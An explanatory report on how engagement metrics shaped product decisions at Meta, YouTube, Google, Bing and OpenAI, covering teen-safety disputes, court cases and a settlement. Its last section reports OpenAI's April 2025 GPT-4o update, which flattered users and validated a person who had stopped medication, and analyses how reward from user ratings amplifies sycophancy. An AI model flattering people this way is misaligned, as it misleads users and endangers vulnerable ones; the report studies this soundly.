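Project Daisy tested hiding like counts on other people's posts, though users could still see the counts on their own. Instagram's researchers believed that like counts led people, especially teenage girls, to compare themselves with others and feel worse. Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, announced in November 2019 that the test would come to the United States. According to the states' complaint, which HackerNoon republished, he said at a conference that month that the company would make "decisions that hurt the business" if they were good for people's well-being.

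In internal documents quoted in the brief, researchers reported that the Daisy test made users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves and reduced how often teenagers and adults compared their likes. It also lowered ad revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, or about seven seconds a day for someone who uses Instagram for 40 minutes. The revenue loss mattered more because 1% is a large sum for a company of Meta's size.

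Not all the evidence on well-being was favorable. In a slide they showed Zuckerberg in 2020, staff wrote, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Screenagers, a site about teenagers and screens. Both sets of results can be right, because hiding likes could reduce one kind of comparison without affecting a broad measure of well-being, which depends on much else in a person's life. But the lawyers omit the slide from their account of Daisy, which is the sort of selection Meta complains about.

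Zuckerberg saw "something nice" in not quantifying likes but was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive. According to an internal document, Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had shown him at a February review. According to another, the objection was that Daisy was "pretty negative to FB metrics". Staff who supported the change complained that the company had set the bar for well-being improvements "too high to be achievable". Meta may have rejected the default because of the lost revenue, because the benefit looked small, or because the benefit looked too small to justify the lost revenue. The quotations don't show which reason was decisive, so Daisy is a less certain case of lock-in than the refusal to launch private accounts in August 2020.

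In April 2021 Mosseri announced a test that let people choose whether to see the counts. He said some users had found hiding them helpful, while others wanted to see them "to track what's popular", according to Fortune (2021). The next month Meta's *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (2021) explained that people wanted different things from Instagram and that each user could now hide the counts. These differing preferences are a reasonable argument for offering a choice, but they don't settle what the default should be for a 13-year-old.

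### Settings that few people turned on

The choice of default mattered because hardly anyone used the optional controls. The brief gives these rates, which cover different groups and periods:

| Optional control | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | 3.48% of young Instagram users |
| Take a Break (reminders to stop) | 0.45% |
| Parental supervision on Instagram | 0.38% of young users |
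| Quiet Mode (fewer notifications) | 0.26% of Instagram users |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

According to Meta's own research, most users did not know the tools existed and were unlikely to look for them in the settings. This could explain the low uptake, though low uptake can also mean that people don't want a feature.

The team behind Take a Break wanted to test the reminders as a default for new teenagers but could not. Leaders considered such a launch a "one-way door", because switching off a safety feature later would look bad. A planning document also told staff to disregard versions with "material ecosystem regressions", which the lawyers interpret as losses of growth, engagement or revenue. This condition resembles the one Stepanov recorded for Facebook's feed, and neither included a figure for a material loss. Meta launched the optional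 version, which it expected to have no effect on time spent or revenue. If Meta was right about time spent, the reminders probably shortened few of the long sessions they were meant to shorten.

The states suing Meta questioned Mosseri about the reminders in court in August 2026. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used them (Michigan Public, 2026), and Mosseri said they had helped "not nearly as much as we hoped". In 2021 Meta had told the public that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Mosseri admitted that the company had not disclosed how few had set them, according to SBS. He said the low uptake no longer mattered once Meta turned the reminders on by default in late 2024. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

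A dispute over cosmetic surgery filters, which reshape users' faces, followed a similar course but involved less measurement. Meta banned the filters in October 2019 and consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended prohibiting them. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, allowing people to create and share the filters but not letting Instagram promote them in its effects gallery. The decision document listed competition and growth among the considerations, since any restriction might send users elsewhere. The lawyers cite no test result to support that prediction. An executive whose teenage daughter had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, wrote to Zuckerberg that lifting the ban was the wrong call.

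Meta's ranking system had a guardrail metric for safety. Under its technical documents, a ranking change could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users overall. The lawyers call this shocking, and Meta's own expert conceded that the looser limit could plausibly protect teenagers less than it should. There may be an innocent explanation, since measurements of a smaller group vary more by chance, so a tight limit would block many harmless changes. But to protect teenagers more, Meta could have run longer tests instead of setting a looser limit.

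### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In 2026 juries began to rule on whether Meta was responsible for harm to young people. In Los Angeles, a woman identified as K.G.M. had sued over her use of Instagram and YouTube. Her trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide many similar ones. On March 25 the jury found against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, and awarded her $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

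This verdict is the most direct jury decision on design for engagement. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn it in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that YouTube was appealing too.

A New Mexico jury reached its verdict a day before the Los Angeles jury did, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties after finding that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community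 at large. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories, with psychological harm to children as their pollution.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programs, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

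The pollution comparison is relevant to how Meta weighed its fixes. A factory's accounts can look healthy because they leave out the harm its smoke does to the neighbors, and a usage metric likewise leaves out harm that doesn't make people use the product less. But neither jury's verdict established why Meta held back private accounts in 2020 or made hidden like counts optional. Explanations for those decisions still rest on documents, testimony and the lawyers' allegations.

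### The settlement with the states

On June 29, Gonzalez Rogers ruled in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Meta could not have the states' case dismissed without a trial, and the case then went to trial in Oakland. She decided one element in the states' favor. Nobody disputed that Meta had not followed the notice and parental consent requirements of the federal law on the privacy of children under 13. Meta argued that it doesn't allow such children on its platforms.

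The trial ended in a settlement on August 26. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. The court therefore did not decide the question at trial, which was whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors.

Several of the agreement's terms revive ideas from the internal disputes. Instagram and Facebook will hide like counts from teenagers by default, six and a half years after Zuckerberg's review of Project Daisy. They will also withhold cosmetic surgery filters from teenagers, pause their use after 60 and 90 minutes a day, and limit most use to two hours a day. Meta said it would keep placing teenagers in private accounts on Instagram. A parent can relax the restrictions through a linked account, but a product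 team can no longer drop them because a test shows a fall in time spent. The agreement lasts ten years.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) called the settlement a bad deal for all users, especially teenagers. To apply the restrictions, Meta must estimate the age of adults as well as minors, and it will treat new users as teenagers if they decline. The agreement limits how often the estimates may mistake a minor for an adult, but not how often they may mistake an adult for a minor. EFF also objects that teenagers must give their parents detailed information, including the usernames of people they message, before anyone can loosen the limits. It would prefer that time limits and feeds without personalized ranking be optional for users of any age. The uptake figures suggest that few teenagers would choose them, though more might if the settings were easier to find than the ones Meta placed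 deep in its menus.

Lawyers told The Information that the settlement was unlikely to help Meta in its wider legal fight over harm to underage users. On October 30, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles bellwether trial, Meta settled with the plaintiff, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

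## Companies that accepted a fall in their numbers

Companies sometimes ship a change even though it lowers a number they watch closely. Facebook did this in late 2017, giving up 50 million hours of use a day. YouTube did it in 2012 and took a similar risk in 2019, and Google cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half. In most of these cases, the company expected to benefit overall because it had concluded that the fall was temporary or that it had been tracking the wrong number. Companies that knowingly took a lasting loss are much harder to find.

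### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommendation software was designed to maximize clicks, and every click counted as a view. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who took over search and recommendations early that year, noticed that people were switching between videos instead of finishing them. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. A thumbnail showed a punch, but the video was of a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer then clicked on another video, and the software counted each disappointing video as a success.

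In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time, the time people spend viewing videos, as the goal. The blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email from a book by the investor John Doerr. The new ranking went live on March 15, 2012, and YouTube confirmed in 2021 that views had immediately dropped by 20%. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow recalled. He relaxed when the data showed that as many people as before were visiting the site and that watch time was rising.

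Goodrow took calls from video creators whose views and ad income had collapsed after the change. One had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and could no longer pay the mortgage.

YouTube may also have lost viewing time at first, but the evidence is less clear. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that total time on the site had fallen, while the average viewing time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% fall in views combined with that rise would reduce total viewing by about 7%. But the two figures cover different periods, and Goodrow remembered an increase. YouTube later reported that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the switch, so any fall was short-lived.

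YouTube could accept the fall in views because it had changed its goal to watch time. The new goal also suited the business, because longer viewing leaves more room for ads. In a 2012 post explaining the change, YouTube noted that people watched over 4 billion hours a month on the site but several hours of television a day at home, which left it "a lot of growing to do". The episode is good evidence that a company will drop a metric its leaders no longer believe in, but poor evidence that it will give up growth.

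### What watch time rewarded

MediaPost reported that YouTube set a goal in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day, more than seven times the figure in its post. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, thought such a clear goal would energize people. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company used metrics like viewing hours to set staff pay and design its recommendation system. Critics inside and outside YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

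The new metric counted time that viewers later regretted as a success, just as the old one had counted frustrated clicks. Goodrow acknowledged this in the 2021 account, writing that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To distinguish time that viewers valued from time they regretted, YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who had not answered.

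But a survey cannot identify a bad video that its viewers like. Goodrow acknowledged that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed Bergen and Shaw to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. User ratings of a chatbot likewise cannot identify flattery as a problem if users like it.

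### Borderline videos, 2019

In January 2019 YouTube began recommending borderline videos less, without removing them. These were videos that came close to breaking its rules but didn't, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked. Human evaluators scored videos on whether they were inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful, and YouTube trained a model to extend their judgments to the whole site. YouTube (2019) described this as the latest in a series of improvements, which had earlier targeted misleading titles. In the United States, the time people spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

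YouTube has not published the effect on its total watch time, but its other figures allow a rough upper estimate. It reported that by 2021, borderline videos reached through recommendations made up well under 1% of viewing. If a 70% cut had brought the share down to 1%, it would have started at a little over 3%. YouTube would then have given up a little over 2% of viewing, even if nobody watched anything else instead. The 70% figure is for the United States, while the 1% figure seems to be worldwide, so this estimate can only suggest the scale.

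Pressure from advertisers made the decision easier. They had begun a boycott in March 2017, and many refused to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube earned less from each one. Goodrow wrote that "responsibility is good for business," but Bergen and Shaw warned that vaguer measures of quality could slow the growth of ad revenue.

Goodrow also wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views apiece than videos saying the Earth is round. Views per video are weak evidence of this because they depend on how often the site recommends a video. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had written in 2018 that people on Facebook engaged more with a post the closer it came to the limit of what the rules allowed, even when they said afterward that they disliked it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content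 Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants in a workshop with staff from seven large platforms had found that low-quality material drew much more engagement.

An earlier YouTube change suggests how both men could be partly right. In 2015 the company started demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. According to Goodrow's account in Doerr's book, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version to measure slow effects. A team that decided at three weeks would have seen only the loss. In his 2021 post, Goodrow gives only the later gain, a 0.5% increase over two and a half months.

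### Ads that teach people to ignore ads

Showing more ads beside Google's search results brings in more money immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, a habit called ads blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this learning at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

Even an ordinary A/B test that runs for several months can miss a slow change in habits, because the seasons and updates to the ad system also affect the results. The researchers therefore added a period at the end in which both groups saw the same ads. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while the control group sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group now clicks less often than the control group, the extra ads it saw earlier must be the reason.

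This design gives no result until the test is over. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day, they showed the extra ads to a new random sample of browsers from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual number. The new sample and the long-exposed group saw the same ads that day, so a difference in their clicking measured what the long-exposed group had learned so far.

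The researchers followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's readiness to click moved quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly along this curve:

learned change after *t* days ≈ *L* × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

*L* is the change people eventually settle at, and *r* is how fast they learn, which was similar in all ten cases. As an invented example, suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, but people eventually become 8% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of 3.4%, but a short test would show mostly the gain.

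Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) reported in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove the learning. They measured quality by an ad's relevance and the page it led to. Google used the findings to predict long-run effects from short tests. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it later reduced the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years. The researchers reported that this was good for both users and the business.

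The researchers gave no revenue figures in their summary. Each data point for their model took a study of about three months, so they had few of them, and they found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict. Still, the method is unusually convincing because it isolates the learning by design instead of relying on statistical adjustment. Google could act because users' irritation eventually showed up in clicks on ads, which it was already counting, and because it had paid for studies long enough to detect the change.

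### Fewer notifications

Facebook got a similar result with notifications. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook sent one group only relevant notifications and compared it with a control group. The first group's time spent fell initially, but after a year it was higher than the control group's. A likely explanation is that a notification can bring someone back within minutes, while people take months to learn that the remaining notifications are worth opening.

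Sigerson and colleagues don't report how large the fall or the later gain was, or how many people took part. The experiment is therefore evidence of a fall followed by a gain, but a company can't use it to estimate how much loss to tolerate while it waits.

Instagram avoided the initial loss. It had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them. Some of those people would have opened the app anyway, so engineers built a model to estimate how much each notification increased the chance that they would. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

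Pinterest's results were less encouraging for anyone who wants quieter apps. For more than a year, it tested badging, which marks an app's icon to show that something new is waiting. Badging raised daily active users by 7% early on. The effect shrank to 2.5% as people got used to the badges, but it did not disappear.

### A gain that Bing did not want

Bing's engineers had to reject a rise in queries and revenue because it came from a bug that spoiled some users' search results. Kohavi and colleagues split queries per user into sessions per user and queries per session, which showed that the rise in queries was misleading.

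Suppose, using invented figures, that a person visits Bing 10 times a month and searches twice per visit, for 20 queries. If bad results push this to 2.2 searches per visit, the total rises 10% to 22 with no extra visits. If the person later gets fed up and visits only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6. Queries per user would look healthy until visits dropped, but measuring visits and queries per visit separately would show from the start that the increase came entirely from more searching per visit.

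A low number of queries per session is not always a good sign either, since people may have given up searching. The number of users can't show whether a change helped them, because the experimenters set the size of each group. The remaining measure is sessions per user.

Bing had evidence that bad experiences make people come back less often. When another bug gave a group of users a very bad experience, the group had not fully recovered three months later. In a 2013 study that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing researchers later made search results worse on purpose. People first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

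However, small effects on sessions per user are hard to detect. Uncertainty about most metrics shrinks as a test runs longer, but it hardly shrinks for this one because the differences between users also grow. Bing therefore needed more users in each test. Rejecting the gain from the bug was also easier than giving up an established feature would have been, because nobody at Bing had wanted the bug and anyone could see that the search results were bad.

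### How often early losses reverse

The general evidence gives less reason than these cases do to expect that a company's numbers will recover after a safety fix if managers are patient. At a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. They thought that published work overstated such reversals because reversals are more interesting. In a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

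Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which a statistically significant early effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change. More often, a negative result became more negative. They saw little value in extending a test that was clearly negative after a couple of weeks. A manager could reasonably cite that advice against a fix that lowered engagement.

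But the workshop participants made exceptions for aggressive charging in games, some pricing tests, and changes to content quality or relevance. Integrity teams often propose changes of this last kind. Facebook, for example, kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of its quality filters. Switching off the filters against clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest effect. After one month the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. A two-month comparison like Netflix's would probably have missed the reversal.

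On social media, a change in ranking may take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users, according to the workshop. If the effect builds up along a curve like the one Google found, a two-week test shows only about 29% of it. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they have the least long-run evidence about the changes that start with the largest losses. The experts' impression that reversals are rare comes partly from tests that companies chose to continue.

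People don't always return to their old level of use once they get accustomed to a change. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users continued to spend substantially less time on the site. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A chronological feed is not a safety fix, though, and in those experiments it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

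A longer test doesn't help a fix that permanently lowers a company's numbers. Instagram's growth team forecast that private accounts would reduce its daily active teenagers by 2.2% within five years. If the forecast was right, a longer test would only have confirmed the loss, and someone with authority would have had to decide that the protection was worth it. YouTube's treatment of borderline videos in 2019 comes closest to such a decision, though advertisers were also pressing the company to act.

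Companies are also more likely to publish the cases that ended well. The people who made the changes at YouTube and Google wrote or supplied the main accounts of them, and a company that removed a harmful feature and permanently lost users would have little reason to announce it. The test of Facebook's quality filters is valuable because the company did not select it to make itself look patient. The one-month result comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a journalist's book.

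## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people so heavily. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had thought something was wrong with the update, but OpenAI released it because users in an A/B test had liked it. Few companies have described a mistake of this kind in as much detail.

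### ChatGPT before the update

Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to develop products and later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. He said this was "controversial at the time" because colleagues cared whether a demonstration was impressive and didn't see why it mattered if people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

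OpenAI had also shipped changes in behavior that it could not fully describe. In August 2024, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, according to experiments and qualitative feedback. OpenAI said it wanted to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

On March 27, 2025, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that employees called GG and described it as more intuitive and collaborative, and better at coding and science. Willison (2025), a developer who tracks AI releases, noted the same day that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between competing answers.

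That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behavior "on our radar". The company therefore had a warning about the chatbot's behavior weeks before the April update, though it came from users rather than staff.

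### Adding thumbs ratings to the training

To turn a raw language model into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers to prompts on whether they are correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

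For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wrote that he had long wondered who regularly clicks it. He also quoted the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who click the thumbs buttons are always judging answers to their own prompts.

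Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all and understood this to be the first time OpenAI had used it as a reward. He may be right that it was the first time the ratings had their own reward signal. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two postmortems, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so OpenAI may have used the ratings in some way before this update.

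The update also included changes meant to improve memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and to supply fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment, in its second postmortem on May 2, was that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not published what that signal was or how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings.

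Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training of this kind can increase agreement with users. In their standard model, training raises the expected reward but also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting behavior. If all agreeing answers to a prompt earn one score and all frank answers earn another, the result reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β*g*)

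Here *g* is the score for agreeing minus the score for being frank, and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. When *g* is negative, training makes agreement rarer.

An invented example shows how three harmless-looking changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time before this training, β is 2, and the old mix of signals scores flattery one point lower than frankness. Training then cuts flattery to about 3%. Now suppose that each of three changes makes flattery 0.4 points more rewarding:

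| Changes included | Value of *g* | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 3% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 7% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 14% |
| All three | +0.2 | 27% |

A team testing one change at a time would see flattery rise from 3% to 7%, which is easy to miss without a test designed to detect it. With all three changes, training would start to encourage flattery instead of restraining it.

Shapira and colleagues' general result allows for answers that earn different scores. Training increases a behavior when, among the answers the model already gives, the behavior tends to go with high reward. Strong enough training can increase flattery even when it scores worse on average, if a few flattering answers score extremely high. In their computational experiments, rewards that favored agreement were common and changed the models' behavior. They analyze agreement with false beliefs, which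 is narrower than the effusive praise in the April update, and they don't study OpenAI's model. But their mechanism closely matches the company's explanation.

The bias in users' ratings need not have been large. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three sets of human choices between answers. It found that people leaned only weakly toward the more agreeable answer, and often where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that people reward flattery everywhere, but the thumbs ratings could still have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, since optimizing hard for a weak preference can magnify it.

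OpenAI was less sure about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect across 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while adding a long, unrelated text slightly reduced it. The users were synthetic and the researchers inserted the profiles themselves, so the figure does not measure memory's effect in April 2025, but the result suggests that OpenAI was right to suspect memory.

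### HH and the testers who doubted it

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in A/B tests. One version, which employees called HH, did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

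HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. According to one member, the team said that HH "felt off". It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's postmortem and the employees' accounts agree on the decision but differ on what staff had said before it:

| | OpenAI | Employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
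|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | A change in tone and style; the model "felt" slightly off | Excessive validation and eagerness to prolong conversations |
| Whether they named sycophancy | Not explicitly, in hands-on testing | Model Behavior opened a Slack channel to discuss it |
| What the A/B test showed | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred it and returned more often |
| Why HH launched | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the vibe check |

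How serious the mistake looks depends on whether the complaint was about tone or sycophancy. A complaint about tone is partly a matter of taste, and a manager might reasonably let users settle it. But under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models were not supposed to be sycophantic, so a complaint about sycophancy was a claim that HH broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the company's stated approach.

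OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Times gives no date for the Slack channel but mentions it before describing the launch decision. The employees' account is more specific than OpenAI's, but both can be true if the testers' formal reports didn't include the Slack discussion.

The testers had no number to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch review, which included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In his essay, Lambert estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good for HH. He argues that researchers build their careers on improving measurable results, so "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky" to them.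 Willison is harsher, writing that OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

Georgetown Law's brief points to a broader weakening of safety work. OpenAI had disbanded one safety team in 2024, and the Financial Times reported on April 10, 2025, that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have made it easier to dismiss the testers' doubts, but even with more time, the existing tests would not necessarily have caught a behavior that none of them measured.

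Lambert also reports that many respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. He thinks the sycophancy came from a simple error in training and evaluation. People who train model behavior at the leading laboratories had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true of those researchers, but Turley's product team was watching retention closely, and HH had stood out partly because people returned to it. OpenAI could have selected a model whose flattery improved its metrics without wanting flattery for its own sake.

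### Launch and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The release notes mentioned better handling of memories and science problems, and subtle changes that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That description sounds much like the behavior that had bothered the Model Behavior team. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "intelligence and personality".

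Complaints began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other reports were more disturbing. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

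Staff gave more than one explanation that week. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The Sunday fix supports this, since OpenAI said changing the prompt had removed much of the harm. But if the prompt had been the only problem, the company would have had little reason to replace the model as well. Teams that met in a hastily arranged war room on Monday concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

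In its first postmortem, published that week, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention the expert testers, so a reader would have taken the episode for a training error that nobody had noticed before launch. In the second postmortem, OpenAI disclosed that some testers had noticed a problem and that the company had overruled them, which makes this postmortem much more useful for understanding lock-in.

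### Why the rollback stopped at GG

OpenAI told users they were getting "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". This was GG, the March version. It may well have been more balanced than HH, but Altman conceded in a public post that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them.

OpenAI could have gone back further, to a version before GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. According to the March release notes, these included cleaner code that more reliably compiled and ran, and a better ability to follow detailed instructions. Programmers and students would have noticed the loss at once, and nothing suggests that the improvements themselves were harmful. But a model's abilities and manner are trained into the same model, so users could not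 have GG's coding with an older version's personality unless OpenAI trained a new one.

This lock-in differed slightly from Facebook's and Instagram's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly criticized the behavior, but it stayed because the quickest way to remove it would have lowered scores that help decide launches. Those scores measured ability, and no published account suggests that OpenAI kept GG to protect its user numbers. OpenAI has not said how large the lost gains would have been, or how much less sycophantic the version before GG was. An earlier version may have had the same problem, since the emails to Altman began in March and GG arrived only near the end of that month.

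In early May, Adler questioned in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the rollback had solved the problem. He wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests before launching HH, and he wondered what they would have shown. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The reporters did not sort the cases by model version, so their count does not show how many a deeper rollback would have prevented. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5.

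### Why test users liked what vocal users hated

Users in the A/B test preferred HH, yet within two days of the launch OpenAI's most vocal users were mocking it. Both reactions can be genuine, because an A/B test measures averages and people who complain on social media are not an average sample. If 1% of ChatGPT's about 500 million weekly users at the time had strongly disliked HH, that would have been five million people, and the test could still have come out clearly in its favor.

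In its first postmortem, OpenAI suggests a different reason, that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". A thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice rates a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once may become irritating when repeated. This explanation fits the ratings better than the finding on daily return. If people had tired of HH within a day or two, fewer should have come back, unless the test was too short to show it. OpenAI has not said how long the test lasted.

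The launch also let users compare ChatGPT's responses. Someone in a test who is told that their business plan is brilliant can't easily know that everyone else is being told the same thing. After April 25, screenshots of ChatGPT praising deliberately bad ideas spread quickly, and they would have made its praise seem worthless even to people who had enjoyed it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for how fast opinion turned against the update.

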